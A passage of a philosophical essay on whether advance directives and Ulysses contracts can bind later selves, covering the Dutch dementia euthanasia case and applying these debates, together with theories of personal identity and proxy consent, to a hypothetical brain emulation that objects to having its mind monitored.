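Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. It may be sad that Margo's earlier hopes for her life came to nothing, but no decision about antibiotics can change her past. Dworkin uses the example of the sailor's boat to reply that we can satisfy some past interests now. That answers the claim that past interests can't matter, but Dresser doesn't need so strong a claim. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives meant to hasten patients' deaths when those patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

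Jaworska's objection is harder for Dworkin to answer, because she accepts much of his framework. She agrees that some people have declined so far that their current interests no longer have authority, but she thinks he draws the line in the wrong place. What he calls the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to hold genuine values with the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's can destroy the second long before the first. A woman whose short-term memory is failing may be constantly confused about what day it is and what to do next, but still care deeply about her family or believe in helping others. She needs help to live by those values. In Jaworska's view, her inability to do so alone doesn't entitle anyone to decide for her by the values she used to have.

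*Respecting the Margins of Agency* (Jaworska, 1999) uses this point against both of Dworkin's arguments. A person who still values things can form new critical interests, so her older ones are not the only ones that count. She also keeps the part of autonomy that matters most. Suppose a woman once prized independence and asked to be allowed to die if she lost it, but no longer cares about independence and cares a great deal about her children. Dworkin would follow the directive, whereas Jaworska would keep her alive.

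Whether this helps Margo depends on whether she values her painting or merely enjoys it, which would be hard for others to tell. In her encyclopedia entry, Jaworska also defends patients who have lost even the ability to value. She argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, while the patient's survival is at stake.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin sets an even lower bar. She holds that a key point of autonomy is to control one's own experience by making choices, which patients may still be able to do even if they can't articulate any values. *Advance decisions in dementia*, a 2019 reply to Dworkin, similarly argues that people with dementia keep some right to decide for themselves because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. A defender of Dworkin could answer that choosing in line with one's values matters far more than getting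 what one happens to prefer.

These writers disagree about how much capacity a person must lose before her earlier choices take over. Dworkin requires the least loss, but even he requires more than an inability to make one complicated decision.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

Margo's document was imaginary, but in 2016 a geriatrician in The Hague acted on a real one, written by a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes the directive and her reasons for it. Her mother had spent many years in a nursing home with dementia, and she was determined not to do the same. Shortly after her diagnosis, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. About a year before her death, she changed it to ask for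 euthanasia "when I consider the time right" and "at my request". Read literally, the new version left the timing to her, and she later lost the ability to choose it.

Her behaviour was ambiguous too. She often said at home that she wanted to die, but not now. When the geriatrician asked her in the nursing home, she answered several times that things had not got that bad yet. One doctor found her cheerful, but she also suffered, partly because she missed her husband. He asked the geriatrician to act on the directive.

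The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and then, with the family's knowledge, put a sedative in the patient's coffee without telling her. The patient drew back when the drip went in. She woke during the injection and tried to sit up, and her family held her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the dose. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that her son-in-law pushed her back onto the bed.

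The official bodies that examined the case disagreed. The euthanasia review committee found the two versions of the directive contradictory and thought the geriatrician should have stopped when the patient resisted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the geriatrician, who had said she would have gone ahead even if the patient had said no. The board held that people with dementia keep the right to refuse euthanasia. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning.

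Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the 2002 euthanasia law. They argued that the woman might have changed her mind (Associated Press, 2020). By the time of the trial, fewer than 20 people with advanced dementia had received euthanasia under the law (Associated Press, 2020). The district court acquitted the doctor in 2019. The case went on to the Supreme Court only to clarify the law, with no further consequences for the doctor (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*).

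In April 2020 the court upheld the acquittal, and in a parallel ruling it quashed the warning. An English summary by the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) sets out when a doctor may grant a written request from someone with advanced dementia:

- The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in that situation. Doctors may interpret the wording in the light of other evidence of what she meant.
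- She must now be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.
- Her words or behaviour must not show that her condition differs from the one she had in mind.

The doctor may also sedate her beforehand if she is likely to behave unpredictably.

The court agreed with Dworkin that an earlier request can justify an act that the patient resists. It did not treat her "not now" as a refusal with its own authority, because she could no longer form and express a will on the matter. But the court also required the patient to be suffering at the time, which Dworkin does not. A Dutch doctor therefore could not lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo, even if she had signed a directive requesting it.

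Dworkin might also have hesitated over this directive, because he requires a decision that contemplated the patient's present circumstances, and this woman may only have postponed hers. Buijsen considers both rulings fundamentally flawed. Someone had to interpret the woman's directive because she could no longer explain it. If Ana's emulation can explain what it wants, there is much less justification for reading Ana's clause generously.

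### Overruling people who can still decide

Respecting a present refusal can also let the patient down. *The Ulysses Contract* (2014), a post on the blog Futility Closet, recounts a case that Morton Winston and colleagues published in 1982. The patient, J.S., had agreed to take part in research on an experimental drug, but refused once he was ill and off his usual antipsychotic medication. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the unit withdrew him. When J.S. was back on his medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

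Widdershoven and Berghmans, two Dutch ethicists, offer one explanation of why J.S.'s earlier consent mattered. They see a Ulysses contract as part of a continuing narrative in which patient and doctor try to make sense of recurrent crises and gain some control over them. This account fits P's repeated episodes, but it gives much less support to overruling a patient who has capacity, because that patient is still helping to shape the narrative and may want to change it.

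Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, go much further and defend overriding some patients who still pass the capacity test. They focus on spiralling, the period when symptoms are returning but a full relapse has not yet begun. Their example is Lucy, a professor with schizophrenia. After a long time without symptoms, she decides she no longer needs her medication, stops taking it, and ends up living on the streets until the police arrest her. Early treatment might prevent this, but when it would help most, she may still be competent to refuse it.

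Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees. Lucy may pass the test for competence both when she signs the contract and when she refuses treatment, but be less competent when she refuses. Doctors could compare the two levels directly, or require a higher level of competence from someone who wants to go against her own contract.

By itself, this argument would imply that a choice made on a good day should bind a person on every worse one, since everyone is less competent when tired or upset, and nobody thinks that. Standing and Lawlor also argue that the contract protects what matters most to the patient, and that a doctor who has a duty of care and ignores her request for help may be neglecting her.

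They also compare the doctor to someone who stops a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge. The man may not know about the damage, so it is reasonable to hold him back long enough to find out whether he does. If he knows and still chooses to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go. Similarly, doctors may treat a patient while they find out whether she has really changed her mind or is spiralling.

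Standing and Lawlor use the way a patient objects to tell whether they have truly reconsidered or are spiralling. A patient who has reconsidered will probably make an appointment to cancel the contract, whereas one who is spiralling may first object after the police have picked them up. Standing and Lawlor say doctors should look for evidence that the patient has rationally reconsidered the plan, rather than judge whether the new decision is wise. They also require that the patient has relapsed before and found the chosen treatment effective. The patient can revoke the contract whenever they are competent and not spiralling. This allows Standing and Lawlor to agree with John Stuart Mill that the state should not enforce agreements that permanently give up a person's liberty, such as selling oneself into slavery.

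Gergel and Owen report that mania usually impairs a patient's capacity to decide. The evidence of impairment is much weaker for borderline personality disorder, which involves intense, rapidly changing emotions and often self-harm. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses patients in Sweden who go to an emergency unit and agree to admission only if the hospital detains them, because they fear they would act on suicidal impulses if they were free to leave. Such a patient is competent when she asks to be detained and probably still competent when she later asks to leave.

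One defence of detaining her is that her earlier request expresses her authentic self. Lundahl and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting wishes is more authentic. People change their minds, and a patient whose new wishes never count would become "a prisoner of her previous self". Lundahl and colleagues suspect that others call her wish to leave inauthentic simply because they think leaving is bad for her.

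They would allow compulsory care only if the patient lacks competence and the care clearly benefits her, whether or not she has signed anything. Part of their case doesn't apply to Ana. They doubt that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide at all, whereas monitoring might well reveal suffering that would otherwise go unnoticed. But their point about competence doesn't depend on those doubts, because they think even a clear benefit wouldn't justify detaining someone who can decide for herself.

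*Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) focuses on values rather than competence. It argues that a person can bind herself only insofar as her earlier decision expresses the values she still has better than her later decision does. Suppose a gambler who cares most about keeping his family's home asks a casino to turn him away. When he later demands to be let in, he may understand exactly what he is doing, but if he still cares most about the home, his earlier request better expresses his values. This theory could therefore let an earlier choice override a competent refusal. In practice, someone would have to judge what the person values and which choice expresses it better, and Lundahl and colleagues say nobody can do that with enough certainty.

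Contract law also holds competent people to commitments they regret. But *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that courts sometimes hesitate to enforce them when the matter is deeply personal. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce an agreement that would have let a woman use frozen embryos after her divorce, because her former husband no longer wanted to become a parent. Having one's mind read for years seems closer to that case than to an ordinary sale.

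### When Ana's emulation objects

An emulation that works as intended can still understand and weigh what monitoring involves, unlike a patient who has lost capacity in a crisis. None of these writers discusses emulations, so their theories apply to them only by analogy.

Dworkin would treat the emulation that objects calmly in case (a) like the Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion while in his right mind. Its refusal is a fresh exercise of autonomy, so it cancels Ana's clause, even if the emulation is likely to regret refusing. Dresser and Jaworska would have even less reason to let Ana's choice prevail.

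An emulation that cares about privacy far more than Ana did may still have the capacity for autonomy. A healthy person who converts to a new religion may break sharply with their old values and still live coherently by the new ones. Dworkin says that a person with dementia has "perhaps" lost the capacity for autonomy if their choices are radically discontinuous with their previous values. Someone who wants to continue the monitoring might cite this remark, but it is tentative and concerns people whose minds are failing.

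Ana may have had a critical interest in ensuring that no emulation of her would ever suffer unnoticed. That interest could outlast her, like the sailor's interest in his boat. But unlike the boat, the emulation has values of its own and can act on them.

Standing and Lawlor would also let the emulation cancel the clause, since it isn't spiralling and has done the equivalent of making an appointment. Franklin-Hall's theory leaves slightly more room for Ana's choice. If the emulation still shares her fear of unnoticed suffering but now finds the monitoring intolerable, Ana's clause might express that fear better than the emulation's refusal does. But Ana presumably valued privacy too, and the emulation knows what constant monitoring is like, which she didn't, so its refusal probably better expresses everything they both value.

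The emulation might not know that the monitor has detected signs of agony. If so, the independent body should tell it, as one would warn the man at the bridge. If the emulation understands the warning and still refuses monitoring, none of these theories gives the body a good reason to continue.

In case (b), the emulation objects during severe distress, and the answer depends on how the distress has affected its capacity. If it is desperate but can still understand and weigh the choice, Dworkin's view again favours the refusal. He counts giving in to temptation against one's settled convictions as an exercise of autonomy, as long as the person could have held to them. By that standard, an emulation that abandons Ana's plan because it dreads another hour of being watched would be acting autonomously.

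If the distress has left the emulation unable to weigh anything, it is more like the Witness deranged by the accident, and Ana's earlier choice could justify continuing to read its states until it recovers. Even then, her clause is weaker than the Witness's document because it contains no instruction to ignore later objections.

Often nobody will be sure whether the emulation has capacity. Lundahl and colleagues would not detain a patient in that situation, while Standing and Lawlor would allow treatment for a limited time if there were signs of spiralling. Their safeguards do not fit Ana, who has had no earlier crisis as an emulation and has never tried being monitored. But reading a score for a few more hours imposes much less than detention and forced medication, and it could show whether the distress is passing. A short delay before stopping the monitoring therefore seems defensible,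 provided someone assesses the emulation's capacity by talking to it rather than from the score, and asks it again once it is calm.

The distress might not pass, and a delay meant to establish what the emulation really wants can't be justified indefinitely. For Dworkin, Ana's choice would keep its authority for as long as the emulation lacked the capacity to make a new one. Dresser would look at what is good for the emulation now, and Jaworska at whatever it still values. Dresser and Jaworska might well support monitoring an emulation in constant pain, but they could do so even if Ana had signed nothing.

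## Is the emulation the person who signed?

The self-binding argument works only if the signer and the objector are the same person. This can be doubted even for ordinary directives. Dementia can take away so many of a patient's memories, values and habits that, on some accounts of personal identity, the person who signed no longer exists and the patient is someone else. Doctors who follow the directive would then be treating one person according to another's wishes.

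According to Buford's *Descendants and Advance Directives* (2014), Dresser was the first to make this objection. It assumes that a person continues to exist only while enough of her psychology carries over. The philosopher Allen Buchanan set out the objection and tried to answer it in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem* (1988). Pattinson's *Advance Refusals and the Personal Identity Objection* quotes his version, in which the process that makes someone incompetent, and so brings her directive into play, can also destroy her identity, which "undercuts entirely the moral authority of the directive". Buchanan called this the slavery argument, because one person would be running another's affairs.

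### Replies that work for dementia

Buchanan answers that damage severe enough to end one person's existence usually leaves no person behind. By a person he means, roughly, a being that is aware of itself over time, can appreciate reasons and can act on purpose. Someone who is permanently unconscious or profoundly demented can do none of these, so the directive enslaves nobody. Buchanan and his co-author Dan Brock add that the earlier person keeps something like a property right over her non-person successor, much as people may decide what happens to their corpses. Jaworska, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this right controversial when the successor is still conscious.

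Readers of Buchanan disagree about whether a patient like Margo, who has changed a great deal but can still make simple choices, is still the person who signed the directive. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, take Buchanan and Brock to require so little psychological continuity that she is. Pattinson thinks Buchanan would regard such a patient as a new person, whom the directive cannot bind.

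Neither reading does much to settle Ana's case. Buchanan and Brock expected few if any real cases in which brain damage destroys one person and leaves a different one alive. But if people do not survive scanning, every successful emulation would replace one person with another. Ana's emulation can reason as well as she could, so it would be a new person, and her property right would give her no say over it because that right covers only successors that are not persons.

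DeGrazia, who calls the objection "the someone else problem", rejects an assumption behind it. He argues that we may not be persons by nature, so a human being could stop being a person and still exist, just as we still exist after we stop being teenagers. On a biological view, each of us is a human animal, and the same animal that signed Margo's directive now has dementia. This view answers the objection to Margo's directive but supports the objection to Ana's clause, because the animal that signed the clause dies before the emulation first runs.

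English law avoids the question. Pattinson imagines Evan, a lifelong vegan who refuses in advance to have an animal heart valve. A brain injury then erases his memories and changes his personality. The patient now identifies as a woman, Eve, who eats meat and wants an animal valve because a mechanical one would limit her exercise. The law still treats Eve as Evan, so she keeps his property and remains liable for his debts and crimes. But Ana will be legally dead, so nobody could use this rule to attribute her signature to the emulation.

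Eve would get her valve in any case, because she is competent to choose it. Identity also makes little difference when an emulation objects calmly a week after waking. If the emulation is Ana, it can revoke her consent unless she validly waived that right, and if it is someone else, it never consented. Identity therefore matters most when the emulation has made no competent decision of its own, either because nobody has asked it yet or because it is too distressed to decide.

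### Would Ana survive the scan?

Philosophers usually discuss this question in terms of uploading, which means moving a mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers (2014) points out in *Mind Uploading* that an emulation could be conscious without being the person whose brain was scanned. A molecule-for-molecule twin of Chalmers would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin.

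According to biological views of personal identity, Ana is a living organism that dies before the scan, so the emulation is someone new. Her signature therefore doesn't count as its consent, just as a mother's signature doesn't count as her adult daughter's.

On psychological views, a person's survival depends on their memories, character and intentions causing later ones. These views disagree about which causal connections count. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes a wide view, which allows any causal connection, from a narrow one, which requires the same brain or other "mental hardware" to carry the person's mental life throughout. On the wide view, a scanner and a computer can provide the connection, so the emulation is like a patient who signed a form before a long anaesthetic. Rothblatt, who regards a digital copy and its original as one person, would also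 count the signature as the emulation's own. On the narrow view, which Weber considers the closest to a standard position, the emulation did not sign the form, even though it remembers doing so.

Philosophers are split. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. About 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a later survey in which 40.1% chose death and 35.2% survival. An emulation preserves less than that machine does, since it has no biological brain.

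*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) compares the survival of a person to that of a nation. Once historians know how the Norman Conquest changed England's people and institutions, there is no further fact to learn about whether the old nation survived. Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If a person divided in two, her relation to each of the resulting people would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival, yet she could not be identical to both.

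On this approach, the weight of Ana's signature depends on how much of her psychology the emulation has, including the wish that led her to sign, so nobody needs to settle whether the emulation is really Ana. If it wakes with that wish, her signature is about as good as its own. If a faulty scan has lost the wish, the signature no longer expresses the will of anyone who exists.

Chalmers gives an argument on each side. For the argument that the emulation is a different person, suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him, so that a biological Dave and a digital one both exist. It seems natural that the biological one is Dave and keeps his possessions and friends. But if the digital one is not Dave while the biological one lives, it is hard to see how destroying the biological one could make the digital one Dave. By this argument, Ana's emulation is not Ana and has not consented.

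Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work in the same way. After 100 months his brain is wholly artificial, and it's hard to name a month when he died. Surgeons could make the same replacement in hours, then in seconds, and finally all at once. If Dave survives every version, Ana might survive her scan, and the emulation would then be the person who signed. Chalmers leans towards the view that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement, which would also make consent easier to check because Ana would be awake throughout and the monitors could keep asking whether she still consented.

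Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that gradual replacement and scanning are equivalent for identity. Weber, who disagrees, reconstructs their argument as a comparison of both procedures with instant replacement, which swaps every neuron at once. An artificial brain built from a scan could be physically the same as one produced by instant replacement, except for its location, and it would be absurd for survival to depend on how many centimetres away it is. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and no particular faster rate seems to be the one that kills the patient. On this argument, a person survives all three procedures or none. Wiley and Koene think a person survives all three, in which case Ana's signature would be the emulation's own as much as it would be hers if surgeons had replaced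 her brain over years.

Weber replies that speed does matter for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a garage replaced every part overnight, it would be a different car. Weber explains that an object lasts only if its earlier states largely cause its later ones, which requires old parts to be in place while new ones settle in. In a toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part counts as old after three units of time. After ten units, 97 parts count as old if one is replaced per unit, 85 if five are, and 70 if ten are. If all are replaced at once, none count as old just after the replacement.

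Weber therefore defends selective optimism, the view that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning. On this view, Ana's signature would bind an emulation produced by gradual replacement, but it would be a stranger's signature to one produced by scanning. Weber's position shows that someone can accept survival through gradual replacement without accepting that Ana survives scanning. It does not show that she dies, because a defender of the wide view denies that a person needs lasting hardware, even if a car does. Selective optimism also has an odd consequence for consent, since two emulations might have exactly the same thoughts, including the same memory of signing, yet only one would have consented and neither could tell which.

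In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) argues that a person could survive uploading in a certain sense. In his thought experiment, you learn that you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live. Most people he asked would save the replica, even though the original would survive the stroke. This may show only that people would choose a healthy successor over living on with severe brain damage themselves.

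Walker's other example is more useful here. Suppose we discovered that aliens had been destroying and rebuilding everyone's body each night. Walker thinks most of us would conclude that we had survived this for years. Surgeons would presumably still accept consent forms that patients had signed the day before. That suggests consent can pass to a copy, at least when there is exactly one copy and it accepts the earlier decision as its own.

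Walker concedes that uploading preserves what philosophers call type identity but not token identity. Two printings of a play, for example, are different tokens of the same type. Being of the same type is not enough for consent, because if two identical emulations were running and one agreed to have its memory edited, that agreement would not permit anyone to edit the other. Walker's defence may give Ana a good reason to be scanned, but it gives less support for treating her signature as the emulation's consent.

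### What people in the field expect

People who work on preserving brains and bodies for possible revival, a field called biostasis, are more optimistic than philosophers. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. One question asked whether a full emulation, done as well as possible, would count as revival for the respondent, or for someone they knew who had signed up for preservation. The answers were:

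- mostly or fully expect that it would: 13 (59%);
- lean towards thinking it would: 3 (14%);
- unsure: 1 (5%);
- lean towards thinking it would not: 1 (5%);
- mostly or fully expect that it would not: 4 (18%).

The sample is tiny, and the organisers recruited it through their own networks and a conference. They acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it, and that their top category combines "mostly" with "fully". They also cite a survey of people interested in cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures), in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

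These figures show that a signer like Ana probably thinks she is consenting to the monitoring of her own mind, not someone else's, but her belief can't make that true. DeGrazia has suggested that a person has more reason to care about a later self if she sees it as a real stage in her life story. Jaworska objects that nobody can acquire a rational self-interest in another person's life by including that person in their own story. Similarly, if the emulation is someone else, Ana can't make it a party to her consent by thinking of it as a later stage of her life.

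The emulation's own opinion about whether it is Ana is not independent evidence either. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would by definition still be enthusiastic. It would say "I am Ana" whether or not Ana had survived. But if it says it stands by what she signed, it is making its own decision, which would count even if it were wrong about who it is.

### Two copies and one signature

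In case (c), two copies of Ana are running and disagree about the monitoring. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* discusses a proposed form of uploading that would produce several minds with the same past. They can't all be identical to the original patient, because they would then be identical to each other, yet one could die while the others lived. The post compares this to an early embryo that splits into twins. It suggests that what the patient cares about may still persist in each mind.

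If both copies are equally continuous with Ana, it would be arbitrary to say that only one inherits her consent. Closest-continuer theories, which Chalmers also discusses, imply that neither does. They identify a person with whichever later being is most closely related to her, so two equal copies would tie and neither would be Ana. Her consent would then lapse as soon as the operator started a second copy, even if the first never found out. An operator could use this to escape inspection, which is a good reason not to base consent on such a theory.

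The philosopher David Lewis's account of division gives the opposite result. As Parfit describes it, two people existed all along and shared their early life. Both were there when Ana signed, so each copy would have given the consent itself and could presumably revoke it for itself. McKenzie and colleagues mention another view among supporters of emulation, that each branch immediately becomes a distinct person. How a monitor should handle the disagreement is a separate problem, but neither copy can claim to be the only one that signed.

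A comparison with debt shows why it is risky to let every copy inherit consent in full. Suppose Ana owed a bank $2,000 and, contrary to present law, the debt passed to her two emulations. The bank could collect half from each, or all of it from one, but it could not collect $4,000. A promise often works similarly. If Ana had promised to sort out a friend's tax return, one copy could do it and the other would have nothing left to do. Permission to read a mind has no such limit, since reading one copy does not use it up. If it passed to every copy, one signature could permit the inspection of a thousand minds. Ana's clause mentions only "her emulation", so it is safer to read it as covering one copy and to have the independent body ask any further copy for its own consent.

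Many people do not think obligations follow the mind. In *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) told 300 Americans about two women whose brains surgeons had swapped. Before the swap, one owed $2,000 as a loan, a promised donation or a tax penalty, and participants decided which bank account the money should come from. Of the 257 who thought someone should pay, 50% took it all from the account tied to the debtor's original body and 21% took it all from the account tied to her mind. The rest split it between the two. Lawyers, accountants and bankers were more likely than others to assign the debt to the body.

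In another of their experiments, 289 people read about a patient who had lost her conscience after brain surgery. They tended to see her as a different person, but the loss made no difference to whether they thought she should repay her loan. Overall, 87% said the patient should repay it. People may therefore hold someone to an old commitment for practical reasons, without believing that she is the same person in any deep sense. In the brain swap, unlike in Ana's case, both bodies survived, each with its own bank account. Someone who thinks commitments stay with the body would find nobody to hold to Ana's.

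Parfit also suggests that if a person has changed so much that her earlier self is almost a different person, she may reasonably say that the earlier self's promises could bind only that self. A promise can still hold when the person who receives it changes this much, because anyone can promise to help "you, and all your later selves".

He illustrates this with a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. The man signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent. She may feel that she owes her promise to the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

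The independent body promised Ana that it would watch over her emulation. That promise is a reason to keep offering to monitor the emulation, but it cannot take the place of the emulation's permission. The body might take the same attitude as the wife and hold that, since Ana is dead, nobody can release it from the promise. But the wife only has to withhold her consent to keep her promise, whereas the body would have to read someone's mind. A person who promises a dying friend to look after his children likewise has a lasting duty to offer help, but no right to force it on them once they are grown up.

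### Consent that fades

Identity is all or nothing, but psychological ties come in degrees. Parfit calls direct ties, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, "connectedness", and an overlapping chain of them "continuity". A woman of eighty may have few direct ties to a particular day in her childhood even though the chain has never broken. Parfit suggests that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it may matter less. A convict with only weak ties to the man who committed the crime long ago might deserve less punishment, which would be one justification for time limits on prosecution. Similarly, Ana's consent might have most authority when the emulation wakes and less as its ties to her weaken.

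Gligorov and Vitrano apply this idea to directives. They would ask how psychologically similar the patient is to the person who signed, and leave the puzzle of identity unsolved. Jenny at eighteen may be much like Jenny at twelve, and Jenny at thirty-five much like Jenny at eighteen, even though Jenny at thirty-five has little in common with Jenny at twelve. If a patient has become different enough from the signer, they think others should question the directive and perhaps revoke it. Margo, who no longer cares about the independence she once prized, might fail this test, while Ana's emulation would at first pass it easily.

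To see how the authority might fade, suppose an emulation loses 5% of its remaining psychological ties to Ana in each year it experiences. It would keep about 60% of them after ten years and 36% after twenty. At ten times human speed, it would fall to 60% in one calendar year. The figures are invented, because nobody knows how to count psychological ties, but they show that a time limit on Ana's consent should depend on how much time the emulation has experienced. Dutch directives must already state how long they remain valid. The permission could also narrow in stages, from continuous reading to an automatic alarm, and then lapse unless the emulation agrees again.

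Overall similarity is a crude measure, though, because sharing Ana's reasons for signing matters more than sharing her other traits. An emulation might take up religion and lose interest in its old friends but still share her fear of suffering unnoticed. Another might be like her in every respect except that it now hates being watched. The obvious way to check whether an emulation still shares her reasons is to ask it, since measuring this from its neural states would require the access that is in question.

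An operator could also keep the authority from fading by restoring the emulation to its original scanned state every month. Its ties to Ana would then stay at full strength, but only because the operator kept erasing everything that might have changed its mind, so consent maintained this way would be worth very little.

A strong connection to Ana doesn't help justify overruling the emulation's competent refusal either, because a closer connection gives the emulation a better claim to her right to revoke.

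Degrees of connection are more useful when the emulation can't decide for itself. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that even within one life, a person's self-interested concern for her earlier and later selves should weaken as her psychological ties to them weaken. If, a month after waking, the emulation becomes too distressed to weigh its options, Ana's clause may be the best available evidence of what it would want. If this happens after fifty years, what it said about monitoring when it was last calm is a much better guide.

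## If the emulation is a new person, can anyone consent for it?

If Ana did not survive the scan, her emulation is somebody else, and her signature doesn't count as its consent. Another person might still be able to consent on its behalf. Parents consent to operations on newborns, and guardians consent for adults who have never been able to decide for themselves. Anyone who gives proxy consent in this way ought to act for the good of the person who can't consent.

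Rothblatt comes closest to applying this idea to copied minds, though she writes about "mindclones" rather than emulations. Software would build a mindclone from a mindfile, a collection of records of a person's life and thoughts. A mindclone would be more like the language model trained on a diary than like a scanned brain, so there is more reason to doubt that it would feel anything. But her arguments about consent assume only that the copy is conscious, so they apply to Ana's emulation too.

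### Rothblatt's two routes

In *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* (2011), an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Rothblatt gives two answers to the question of how anyone could ethically test software that creates a conscious mind when that mind has not agreed to the test.

One answer is that the original's consent is enough because the emulation, which Rothblatt calls a mindclone, is the same person. She compares creating a mindclone to plastic surgery. A person may authorise one operation on their face or twenty-two, even if the result is almost unrecognisable, because the face is theirs. In her view, a mindclone likewise expands an existing consciousness, and any pain it feels happens to someone who chose this. She adds that each of us is partly a patchwork of other people's habits and ideas, and that a mindclone takes far more from its original than we take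 from others.

The patchwork argument doesn't establish much, since a daughter who got most of her habits and opinions from her mother still gives her own consent. The comparison with surgery is better, but it doesn't justify overruling the emulation, because a patient who has authorised twenty-two operations can still refuse the third.

Rothblatt's other answer is that somebody can consent for the mindclone as a new being. That could be a lawyer, a "certified cyberpsychiatrist" or an institutional review board (a committee that approves research on human subjects). Whoever consents must put the new being's interests ahead of the experiment's success, and may attach conditions. If the mindclone complains that it never asked to exist, Rothblatt replies that nobody can decide whether to be born, so parents or an ethics committee must consent instead, and must avoid intentionally causing harm.

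This reply applies to creating the emulation, since nobody could have asked it beforehand whether it wanted to exist. It doesn't apply to monitoring, because someone can ask the emulation about that as soon as it can hold a conversation.

Rothblatt would also have researchers build the mindclone's reasoning, feelings and memories as separate modules. The review board would at first let them connect only small parts of these for a short time, much as drug companies begin with a tiny dose. A scan copies everything at once, so an emulation doesn't come in modules, but an operator could still begin with runs of a few seconds.

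Rothblatt accepts that researchers may create some "tortured minds" by accident. If test equipment indicates a serious problem, she wants the operators to put the mindclone promptly into "sleep-mode" so that it doesn't suffer. This is welfare monitoring with a power to intervene, which Ana's clause does not grant. Rothblatt presents it as a practical precaution and doesn't discuss whether a mindclone might object.

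Rothblatt is generally optimistic about such objections. In the 1980s she started Geostar, a company that tracked trucks by satellite. Many people expected the drivers to rip the locators off their cabs, but she says none did, because the tracking helped them find loads and earn more. An emulation might welcome monitoring for similar reasons. But the drivers could look for another job, and the locators couldn't read their thoughts.

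### Asking the copy itself

Rothblatt also founded Terasem, a transhumanist group that has staged mock trials about software minds. *Health beyond the carbon barrier* describes one from 2007 in which a man sued a software being to get his money back, and the judge asked whether this was the equivalent of "suing a toaster oven". Terasem collects mindfiles for an experiment that aims to turn them into conscious copies. Rothblatt (2008) held that respect for autonomy requires informed consent from everyone to be revived.

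In 2012 she found a flaw in the experiment's protocol. A copy that was conscious but not equivalent to the original would be a research subject whom nobody had asked for consent. If the copy was not conscious, there would be nobody to wrong, and if it was both conscious and equivalent, then on her view it would be the original, who had consented. Early emulations could easily be conscious without being equivalent, since a flawed scan might produce a clear thinker with a different temperament from Ana's.

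Rothblatt's remedy was to ask the software mind for its consent at regular intervals. This is much better than a single signature, and nobody has to settle first whether the copy is equivalent to the original. If Ana's emulation is Ana, she can reconsider her decision, and if it is someone else, that person can decide for the first time.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explains why an emulation's consent is hard to obtain and to keep valid. Its example is Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers, whom a company retrains for millions of subjective years until she is safe and useful. Her mind changes so much that her consent at one point doesn't guarantee that she still consents later. Asking her regularly would help with that, but it wouldn't solve the problem that she can't consent in advance to the process that gives her the ability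 to consent. Ana's emulation should have less of this problem, since it ought to wake up able to answer.

If an emulation runs at ten times human speed, a question asked every calendar month would reach it only once in every ten months of its own life. Its answer would mean little if the operator planned to switch it off for saying no. The operator could also restore a saved copy and reword the question until the emulation said yes, then delete the copies that had refused. The independent body should therefore ask the question itself and have access to a record of every run, including those the operator discards.

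Sandberg, quoted in Gizmodo, warns that emulations may have rights but "be unable to express" their wishes. Somebody would then have to decide for them, and who that is matters a great deal.

### Vulnerability that nobody agreed to

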